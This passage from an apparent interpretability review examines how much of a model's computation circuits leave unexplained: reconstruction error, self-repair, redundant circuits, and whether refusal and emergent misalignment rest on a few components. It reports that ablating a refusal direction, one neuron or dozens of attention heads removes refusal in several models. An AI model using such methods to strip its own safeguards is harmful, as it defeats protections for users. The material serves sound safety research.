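This rule limits the total influence removed, whereas a fixed threshold limits the size of each effect removed. If a hundred nodes had equal influence, the default setting would keep 80, and a fixed threshold could remove them all. Later papers use similar settings. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 80% of the influence for features and 95% for links. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also applies a cut-off before pruning, computing links only for the 7,500 most influential features. The influence of the others never enters the graph, so the pruning percentage doesn't count it.

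Newer transcoders still leave much of a model's computation unexplained. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness of 0.902 on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base.

A high score doesn't mean anyone understands the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from the model's own neurons, and using all of them gives a replacement score of 1.0 because nothing is left to reconstruct. The scores also leave out whatever the method holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the model's attention, so the graph can show which words information came from but not why the model attended to them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph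 traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt, but it didn't show how the model identified B as the correct answer, and no error node represented that missing step.

Influence only approximates a causal effect. When Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the real model, the measured effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. A pruned graph that keeps 80% of the influence may therefore keep a larger or smaller share of the behaviour.

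### Unexplained variance and lost performance

For sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the simplest measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It compares the reconstruction *ŷ* of a layer's activity *y* with a constant guess at the average activity *ȳ*:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2}$$

The unexplained share is 0% for a perfect reconstruction and 100% for the constant guess. Zhuo and colleagues report 27% for their transcoder, averaged over the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. With an equal number of active features in every layer, the share was over 40% in layers 15–19 and under 4% in the last layer. Letting the transcoder use more features in the difficult layers lowered the share there by less than two percentage points. The calculation excluded words with extremely large activity, nearly all of them at the start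 of a text.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and found that reconstruction error grew with model size. Each autoencoder had 64 active features and a dictionary eight times as wide as the activations.

Variance is a poor measure of importance, because a direction with hardly any variance may still determine an answer. Researchers therefore also replace the real activity with its reconstruction, run the model, and measure how much its loss increases. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An increase of 0.1 nats means that this probability typically fell by about 10%.

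*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports increases of 0.08 to 0.24 nats for nine models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the increase fell from 0.115 to 0.065 when the real activity along the direction with the most variance bypassed the autoencoder. Poor reconstruction of that one direction, out of thousands, had therefore caused nearly half the increase. The increase also depends on how much of the model researchers replace. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) replaces all four MLP layers of a small model at once, which is a stricter test than replacing one layer because later layers receive the errors of earlier ones.

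### Loss in terms of training compute

It is hard to tell whether 0.1 nats is a lot. A common solution is to compare it with the damage from setting the activity to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{clean}}}$$

The three losses are the model's losses with zeroed, reconstructed and real activity. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) criticises this measure because zeroing the main stream of activity does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. OpenAI's 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but with reconstructed activity, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

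The conversion uses the curve of loss against training compute. Researchers find the point on the curve where an ordinary model has the same loss as the model with reconstructed activity. For illustration, suppose that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. If a model's loss rises from *L* to *L′*, the equivalent share of its compute is

$$\frac{C'}{C}=\left(\frac{L}{L'}\right)^{1/0.05}=\left(\frac{L}{L'}\right)^{20}$$

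If the clean loss is 2 nats and zeroing raises it to 12, recovering 98.2% leaves an increase of 0.18 nats. Under the formula, that increase corresponds to 18% of the original compute. Small increases in loss correspond to large differences in compute because the curve relating them is flat.

Later work has not settled on this measure. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports loss recovered relative to zeroed activity, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the increase in loss in nats. Applying the illustrative curve to four of its models shows roughly what the newer figures mean.

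| Model | Loss with real activity | Increase | Rough compute equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 52% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 41% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 21% |

The last column depends heavily on the assumed curve. With an exponent of −0.1 instead of −0.05, the figure for Pythia-6.9B would be 46%. The percentages are also not comparable with the 10% for GPT-4, which came from a different model, autoencoder and curve.

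Some of the activity that an autoencoder reconstructs may also remain unexplained. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested this on GPT-2 by predicting each feature's activity from simple text patterns and running the model on the predictions. The result was better than an account based only on pairs of neighbouring words, but the test was much more demanding than using the features' real activity. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible state, which would let it reconstruct all the activity without explaining any of it.

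### Why a small average can hide a rare behaviour

These losses are all averages over ordinary text, where behaviour that matters for safety may be very rare. Suppose a model decides whether to refuse a request at one word in 10,000, and the reconstruction raises the loss there by 5 nats. A 90% probability of refusal would drop to 0.6%, but the average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats. That is less than a hundredth of the smallest increase that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports. The study's sample of about 18,000 predictions per model would include around two such words.

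Reconstruction may well be worst on the unusual text that matters here, because the dictionary was trained on typical text. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write a program to steal passwords. The request was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

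Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the remainder on prompts that produce the behaviour, using an output measure that reflects it, such as the probability of refusing. In the example above, 100 such prompts would reveal the loss of the refusal, whereas millions of words of ordinary text might not.

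## Removing components in groups

Measuring the remainder tells researchers how much a circuit leaves out, but not which components supply it. Removing the omitted components one at a time may not identify them either, because a component's own effect can be close to zero even when the behaviour depends on the group it belongs to. (Removing a component here means replacing its activity with zero, an average or its value on a corrupted prompt.)

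### Thin sharing and redundancy

One cause is that the effect is spread thinly, as in the earlier example of a hundred edges that each add 0.02 logits. Each edge has an effect of its own, which you can detect with enough prompts. The other cause is redundancy, where several components can do the same job. Suppose heads A and B both pass the right name to a later component, which adds 2 logits if it receives the name from either of them.

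| Heads removed | Logit difference | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | −2 |

Removing any one head has exactly zero effect on every prompt, so using more prompts won't help. Removing the heads together has the full effect of 2 logits.

Patching in the other direction does reveal these heads, because if both start out corrupted, restoring either one brings back the full 2 logits. But if the later component needed both heads, restoring one would have no effect, even though removing one would destroy the behaviour.

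### Self-repair

In real models, redundancy often takes the form of self-repair. The first known case came in 2022, when Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. These heads contribute more when the main name movers are missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing the main heads while holding the backups at their usual output lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was preserving the behaviour.

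McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly disabling units during training.

Some of the compensation comes from components that normally lower the answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object circuit to two negative heads. These heads suppress names that earlier heads have promoted, so removing the name movers weakens the suppression.

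Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Other parts of the model compensated for many later-layer heads, but a small, noticeable effect remained. Sampling noise or a pruning threshold may hide an effect that small, so self-repair and an ordinary detection limit can together cause a component to be left out of a circuit.

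### Were the backups already active?

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until it is needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are active all along. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons and measured how much other components contributed. Within the normal range of activity, the contribution of component *r* roughly followed a straight line:

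$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The dose λ is 1 when the core signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. If γ<sub>r</sub> is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Of the 81 components tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights.

When a later head partly cancels the main heads' output, the effects of removing them separately can fail to add up to the effect of removing them together, even if the later head always follows the same rule. Suppose the main heads supply 3 logits and the later head always subtracts a third of whatever they supply, leaving 2. Removing only the main heads loses 2 logits, and removing only the later head gains 1, so the separate effects add up to a loss of 1. Removing both loses 2.

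In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fit the linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights. The other three are unexplained, and the main experiments cover only one task. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every single-component measurement on the intact model. But the known backups contributed 0.57 logits before anyone removed the name movers, so they were not perfectly dormant. If most compensation is proportional, researchers could find it by weakening the main signal slightly, but finding a perfectly dormant backup would require removing the main components first.

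### Different circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy may also let a search find several different circuits for the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. They attached a trainable on/off switch to every edge and trained the switches to preserve the right answer while leaving few edges on. After finding one circuit, they added a penalty for reusing its edges and searched again.

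For the indirect-object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 in common. Each circuit gave the right name every time with all edges outside it set to zero. The same method found pairs with little overlap for every other task Chen and colleagues tried. They conclude that a model has many valid circuits for a task, all present when the model runs normally.

However, the two circuits are not simply backups for each other. Removing the first leaves 1,193 edges of the second in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, slightly below chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the edges outside both circuits interfere. Training also rewarded circuits whose removal destroyed the behaviour, which favours including any edge that every route depends on.

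Some evidence suggests that the circuits share a core. Twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them alone reached 86.7%. Removing any one of those three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing these three edges one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

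Measuring accuracy can produce this pattern even when the edges aren't redundant. If two edges each add 2 logits to a total margin of 3, removing either leaves the right name ahead by 1, and removing both puts the wrong name ahead by 1. The logit difference would show both effects clearly. Addition doesn't fully explain the result, though, because removing the third edge made almost no further difference. The core also wasn't always essential. When Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each half without any of the three edges.

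In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. The models had to copy a sequence, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The words came from four frequency bands, plus a mixed condition. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, even pairs of circuits for the same band had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.385.

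The edges common to all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy in that model, compared with 88% for the full circuits. Adding the edges found in at least three conditions raised accuracy to nearly that of the full circuits. Adding the edges found for only one band instead also raised it by about 76 percentage points. Adding either group was enough, much like keeping either head A or head B in the example. The band-specific edges helped on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own, depending on the model, but they did not work without the common edges.

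Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits share one mechanism and that ACDC chooses somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable edges. As a positive control, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the resulting circuits did differ in function. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3–2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own word-frequency band, depending on the model. The measured advantages were 1.6–2.9 points and statistically significant, but they nearly vanished when activity was replaced with zeros. This is weak evidence against specialisation, because zeroing also reduced the three largest models' performance almost to chance. When average activity was used instead, those models showed advantages of 5–7 points that weren't significant. Some specialisation by word frequency therefore remains possible, but it would be small compared with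 what the circuits share.

### A search for a backup circuit

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched directly for a backup. They studied whether models expect a living agent, such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the", or an inanimate cause, such as "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". They used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in GPT-2 small and in each of three models with 3–4 billion parameters. The circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 and 7–13% in the other models.

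They then removed edges from the full models in groups of 20, counting parallel connections between the same two components as one edge.

| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Without the most damaging block from ranks 21–200 | Without the most damaging of 100 random sets from those ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
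| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The top 20 edges matter most, but the others also matter. Removing a single lower-ranked block reduced the effect by up to 42%.

Punzo and colleagues looked for a backup circuit by removing the entire original circuit and repeating the search on the remaining edges. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they removed only the top 20 edges, faithfulness reached at most 0.056.

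The second search adds little to the first result. Without the top 20 edges, the whole remaining network scored only 0.014–0.056, so no backup had taken over by itself. Removing those edges may also have disabled potential backups. One of the highest-ranked edges carries the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later components. Cutting that edge could deprive both the main route and any later backup of this information. In the indirect-object circuit, by contrast, the name movers come late, so removing them doesn't deprive their backups of the information they need. The test is good evidence against an independent route that starts at the input, but weaker evidence against redundancy later in the network. Punzo and colleagues note that finding a backup could require a different search objective or a much larger set of edges.

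### How to choose the groups

Researchers can't test every group, because each extra component doubles the number of possible subsets. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and 30,000 edges form about 450 million pairs. Wang and colleagues had to sample subsets even for their 26-head circuit. Researchers therefore need some rule for picking groups, and each rule misses different ones.

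| Strategy | Groups to remove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nested blocks | The top 10 components by individual score, then the top 20, and so on | Redundant components, because their low scores put them near the bottom |
| Separate blocks | Ranks 1–20, 21–40, and so on | Redundant partners in different blocks |
| Random subsets | Components drawn by chance | Partners that seldom occur in the same draw |
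| Known set first | The main components, then each other component in turn | Backups for components outside the known set, and backups that cover for one another |
| Learned masks | A set found by training on/off switches | Alternatives to the set that training happens to find |

Removing blocks or random subsets of components can reveal thin sharing, because small effects in the same direction add up. It is much worse at finding redundancy. If each random subset includes 1% of the components, as in the AtP* diagnostic, only one subset in 10,000 will contain both members of a particular redundant pair. If researchers divide 30,000 edges at random into blocks of 100, a given pair will share a block about one time in 300. Larger groups contain more pairs, but removing them may destroy the behaviour for unrelated reasons.

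Repeatedly halving an important group can locate a single strong component. With heads A and B, the search fails once they land in different halves, because removing either half alone has no effect.

Removing a known set first can be much more efficient. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered afterwards. This ranking identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. But the method depends on removing the right set. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC averaged 0.40, no better than guessing. The method's scores also correlated only weakly with measured compensation across a wider range of behaviours (average rank correlation 0.12).

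Any group test needs a control, because removing many components at once may harm the model just by disturbing it. Punzo and colleagues used random groups of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a stricter control for an image model, replacing a block's output with unrelated activity of the same magnitude. In that model, compensation depended on the content of the missing block, not just on the size of the disturbance.

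Researchers also have to state whether a group is made up of components or edges. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, keeping every outgoing edge of the core's components, rather than only the core edges, raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

### Training a model to use fewer edges

Another approach is to change the model so that fewer components do the work. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this in rounds.

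1. Rank the edges that remain with EAP-IG and cut the weakest, starting with 30% of them.
2. Train a small set of added weights until the model's outputs through the remaining edges match those of the original model.
3. Keep the cut if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points and the model predicts other text almost as well as before. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models, with three runs of each combination. On average, the condensed circuits had about an eighth as many edges as EAP-IG circuits from the unmodified models. Removing all of a circuit's edges had far more effect than removing the same number of random ones. The table gives median results. An edge counts as important on its own if removing only that edge lowered accuracy by at least 5 points.

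| Behaviour | Accuracy without the circuit | Accuracy without random edges | Edges important alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.52 (chance is 0.50) | 0.98 | 15% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4% |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 0.00 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Python documentation | 0.00 | 0.97 | 3% |

In circuits of at most eight edges, every edge was important on its own. No single edge was important in the largest documentation circuit, which had nearly 2,000 edges, or in the typical circuit from an unmodified model. These tests used 96 prompts, so removing an edge had to change at least five answers for the edge to count as important. An edge whose removal lowered the logit difference on every prompt without changing an answer would not have counted.

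The smaller circuits allowed more thorough tests. Senthil Kumar tried every subset of edges in each of the 19 circuits with at most 13 edges. Eleven could not lose any edges without failing the accuracy standard, but one kept 12 edges when three were enough. Tests of every pair of edges in 48 circuits found interactions in every circuit. In 87% of the strong interactions, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, often because removing one edge had already used up most of the available margin. Redundancy produces the opposite pattern, so it can account for at most 13% of the strong interactions. Redundancy may be more common in unmodified models. The condensed indirect-object circuit left out three of the eight known backup heads, probably because they matter little while the main heads are working.

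One objection is that the retrained model differs from the original. It gave the same answers on 96.5% of test prompts, but its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by 9% on Wikipedia articles. More importantly, training it to match the original's outputs does not force it to compute them the same way. Senthil Kumar replies that the condensed edges already ranked highly in the original model. EAP-IG circuits from the unmodified models typically contained all of them.

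One of the paper's tests supports the objection. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object circuit predicts how the answer should change when researchers swap one intermediate signal. The prediction was right 93% of the time in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% in the unmodified model. Condensation apparently made the computation tidier, so the condensed circuit reveals little about whatever made the original less predictable. That could include the weak and redundant contributions that a safety check is meant to detect.

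The objection would be much weaker if a developer deployed the condensed model, because the tests would then apply to the model in use. The developer would still have to accept somewhat worse predictions and know in advance which behaviour to condense. Condensing the indirect-object task made the circuit found by an ordinary search about 16 times smaller, but training on one behaviour typically did not shrink the circuits for the other three. A dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to include would probably stay as spread out as before.

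## Whether safety behaviours are concentrated or spread out

The circuits described so far mostly complete a name, a date or a verb. For safety, we need to know whether refusal, deception, sycophancy or misbehaviour after fine-tuning depends on a few components or on many. Of these, researchers have studied refusal the most. In several models, a single direction in the internal activity controls much of it. But in the one model where researchers have counted the attention heads that help produce that direction, they found dozens.

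### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) averaged chat models' activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in each model's activity. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

Two averages almost always differ, so this method will return a direction whether or not the direction matters. Researchers can test whether it matters by removing it and seeing what changes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, did this in newer models, using harmful requests that were not used to find the direction.

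| Model | Refusals before removal | Refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% |

In Llama, removing the direction also reduced the accuracy of the model's moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. The direction therefore affects more than refusal in that model.

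GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, had no such direction among those tested. One candidate changed 4% of refusals and another changed none. A third candidate ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

The result can also depend on how researchers remove the direction. A second procedure, applied to the same direction in OLMo, did not end refusal. It changed 50 of 100 decisions, 33 of them from compliance to refusal. Random directions changed none, so this direction clearly affects OLMo's decisions.

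### Many heads behind one direction

As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a feature in the model's running sum can combine the outputs of all earlier components, so a single direction can have many sources. If a hundred heads each add 0.02 to the signal along one direction, removing the direction takes away all hundred contributions, while removing one head takes away only 1% of the signal.

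Refusal in OLMo appears to be spread across many attention heads. Reblitz-Richardson scored each head by how specifically it contributes to the refusal direction at the last position before the reply. The top head accounts for 11.7% of the total score and the top ten for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. These figures imply an effective number of components of roughly 30. MLPs, which the head scores don't include, supply 38% of what the model writes at that position.

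The heads ranked 11th to 67th have on average about a twentieth of the top head's score. A circuit of the top ten heads would omit them, and with them more than half of the total score. Yet removing the one direction that they help to build ended refusal completely. Refusal in OLMo therefore looks concentrated when researchers search for directions and spread out when they search for heads.

The scores measure what each head contributes in the normal model, not the effect of removing it, which self-repair could make smaller.

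### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as a missing detail or a task they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6.

Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma's activity made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Each direction can therefore trigger refusal, but these similar results are little evidence of whether the directions normally work in the same way, because at that strength the model refuses almost everything.

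The contrast was clearer when Joad and colleagues removed the directions. They measured how many refusals of harmful requests disappeared after removing each one, and compared this with the effect of removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds.

| Model | Removing one of the eleven directions | Removing the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% |
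| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% |

The mixture may work better because the directions share a common part. Suppose each direction combines this shared part with a part of its own, and any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Removing one direction then leaves half of the signal along the shared part, which may be enough for the model to refuse. The separate parts largely cancel in an average of eleven directions, so removing the average leaves only about 8% of the shared signal. The low figures for single directions could therefore occur without eleven separate mechanisms.

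Some refusals do seem to have an additional source. After Joad and colleagues removed a direction based on safety refusals, the models still declined about 30–50% of the time when a request was incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. The same experiment nearly ended safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the table, so the share of refusals that survives is uncertain. Similarly, a small core of learned features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many others were active in only one or a few.

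Two results from 2025 also complicate the idea of a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, one group found "concept cones", which are infinite families of directions that can each control refusal, and another found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A cone can contain infinitely many directions and still occupy just a few dimensions, because mixing any two directions in different proportions already produces infinitely many more.

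The measured effect of an intervention also depends on what counts as losing the behaviour. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), one intervention on Gemma-2-9B reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. But the model changed the subject in another 15% of cases, so only 10% of its replies were neither refusals nor deflections. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that removing the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than mistaken refusals of harmless ones.

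### Safety neurons and safety heads

Some of the strongest claims that safety behaviours are concentrated come from studies of individual neurons. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites work that places safety in less than 1% of a model's parameters. It assumes this sparsity, then selects neurons whose activity differs greatly between harmful and harmless requests. This method would miss neurons with small but consistent differences, however many there were. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that intervening on one neuron was enough to defeat refusal in seven models, and cites earlier work in which about 5% of neurons restored over 90% of safety behaviour.

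Disabling one part of a model can stop a behaviour even if that part doesn't produce it, just as pulling one fuse can turn off every light in a house. To claim that a neuron produces most of a behaviour, researchers would also have to show how much of the behaviour it can produce without the other contributors.

Tests on attention heads come closer to measuring how much of the behaviour depends on each group. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads in four models with 7–8 billion parameters by how strongly their outputs aligned with the refusal direction. As they removed more of the top-ranked heads, the share of harmful replies rose substantially. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a harmful request after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. That is about 5% of its heads, but nearly twice the number in the whole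 indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small.

Some of the change may be general damage rather than a loss of safety. With 200 heads removed, Qwen-7B replied to 46% of the harmful prompts with some version of "I'm not sure what you mean", and the models' text became very short or incoherent at around 200 removed heads. Removing the same number of random heads would help to distinguish the two effects.

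Huang and colleagues also made the behaviour less concentrated by randomly switching off heads during training, so that the model couldn't rely on any small group of them. Safety then depended on more heads, and removing the top-ranked ones weakened it less. Training therefore partly determines how widely a behaviour is spread. The same method could presumably make an unwanted behaviour harder to locate, if that behaviour were present during the training.

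*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that removing any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left refusal fully intact. This could mean that refusal is spread across many heads, that other heads compensate when one is removed, or that the refusal rate was too close to its maximum to show a small effect. The paper did not test neurons or learned features.

### Misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

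Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that different training sets all strengthen the same internal direction. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that the directions from different training sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other.

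Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the format of the data.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

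Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it misbehave more, whereas removing that model's own direction made it misbehave less. Li and colleagues could also predict much of the misbehaviour before fine-tuning, because prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data later produced worse answers. The average rank correlation between distance from the training data and misbehaviour was −0.73. This suggests that the models generalised from particular data more than they relied on a single mechanism for misbehaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found directions specific to each training domain and no single "evilness" vector.

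Haseeb and Tahir (2026) provide the best evidence for a small group of components in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They then copied the output of each of 368 attention heads from a fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original's activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models, when even one would be very unlikely by chance.

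They then did the reverse, replacing the top five heads' outputs in each fine-tuned model with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the top five.

| Training data | Misaligned replies | With the top five replaced | With random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
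| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top five heads beat every random set and the replies remained coherent, so these heads matter a great deal in these models. But the medical model kept 59% of its misaligned replies, and the other two kept about a quarter. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the five heads together into the original model, its activity moved only 22%, 48% and 52% as far towards the misaligned direction as it had under full fine-tuning. The rest must have come from other heads, interactions between components, or the MLPs, which fine-tuning also changed but the search did not cover.

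### When a large change in activity is not the cause

Researchers can also look for the source of misbehaviour by checking which learned features fine-tuning has changed. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found some change in 7–27% of features, depending on the model and layer, and a small fraction of features accounted for most of the change. But a feature's activity can change a lot without affecting the answer, so the misbehaviour itself may not be concentrated in those features.

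Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) examined this problem at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. An earlier OpenAI method had compared a model before and after fine-tuning, picked the features whose activity changed most, and tested only those by amplifying or suppressing them. Testing every feature was impractical because a typical autoencoder at OpenAI has 2 million. The method therefore could not find any cause outside the features it had picked.

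The newer method uses attribution for the first step. It estimates how much less likely a reply would become if a feature returned to its average activity. As in edge attribution patching, the estimate is a distance times a slope, in this case how far the feature is above its average times how steeply the reply's log-probability rises with the feature's activity.

Suppose one feature is 5 units above its average and the slope along it is 0, while another is 0.2 units above its average and the slope along it is 2. The first feature's attribution is 0 and the second's is 0.4, although the first looks far more important by size of change.

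Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable replies to the same prompts. They ranked features by the difference in attribution within each pair and, for comparison, by change in activity. They then tested the top 100 features from each ranking. The attribution ranking's top 100 contained more features that could raise or lower misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

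They repeated the experiment with a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a failing close to sycophancy. The same feature ranked first on both attribution lists. It was associated with provocative, extreme language. Amplifying it increased both kinds of bad behaviour, raising misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

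Amplifying the feature tests what it can do at high strength, not what share of either behaviour it normally causes. The attribution ranking also has a cut-off, so a thousand features with tiny contributions would go untested.

Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work that found a direction for sycophancy more broadly, but finding a direction doesn't show how many components produce it. None of these experiments measured deception. Results for refusal may be a poor guide to deception, because a refusal is usually visible in the reply, while a deceptive answer can read exactly like an honest one.

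### Do the methods create the concentration?

Perhaps researchers keep finding concentrated mechanisms because their methods can't find any other kind. A difference between two averages is always one direction, a top-five list always has five heads, and a filter for large changes in activity returns only features with large changes. If a behaviour depended on thousands of small contributions, these methods would still return a single direction or a short list.

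The methods can't guarantee that the short list will matter. In a model where 368 heads contributed equally, replacing the top five would have about the same effect as replacing five others. Haseeb and Tahir found gaps of 11, 43 and 32 percentage points between the chosen heads and random ones, on prompts they had not used for the ranking. Selection alone can't explain gaps that large, or why removing one direction ended refusal in OLMo and Qwen.

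The objection is much stronger against the further claim that little else contributes. A ranking does not show how much the heads below the cut-off contribute, and most of the medical model's misbehaviour remained after the heads above it were removed. A few parts can have a large effect without explaining the whole behaviour, so finding them is not enough to call a mechanism "sparse".

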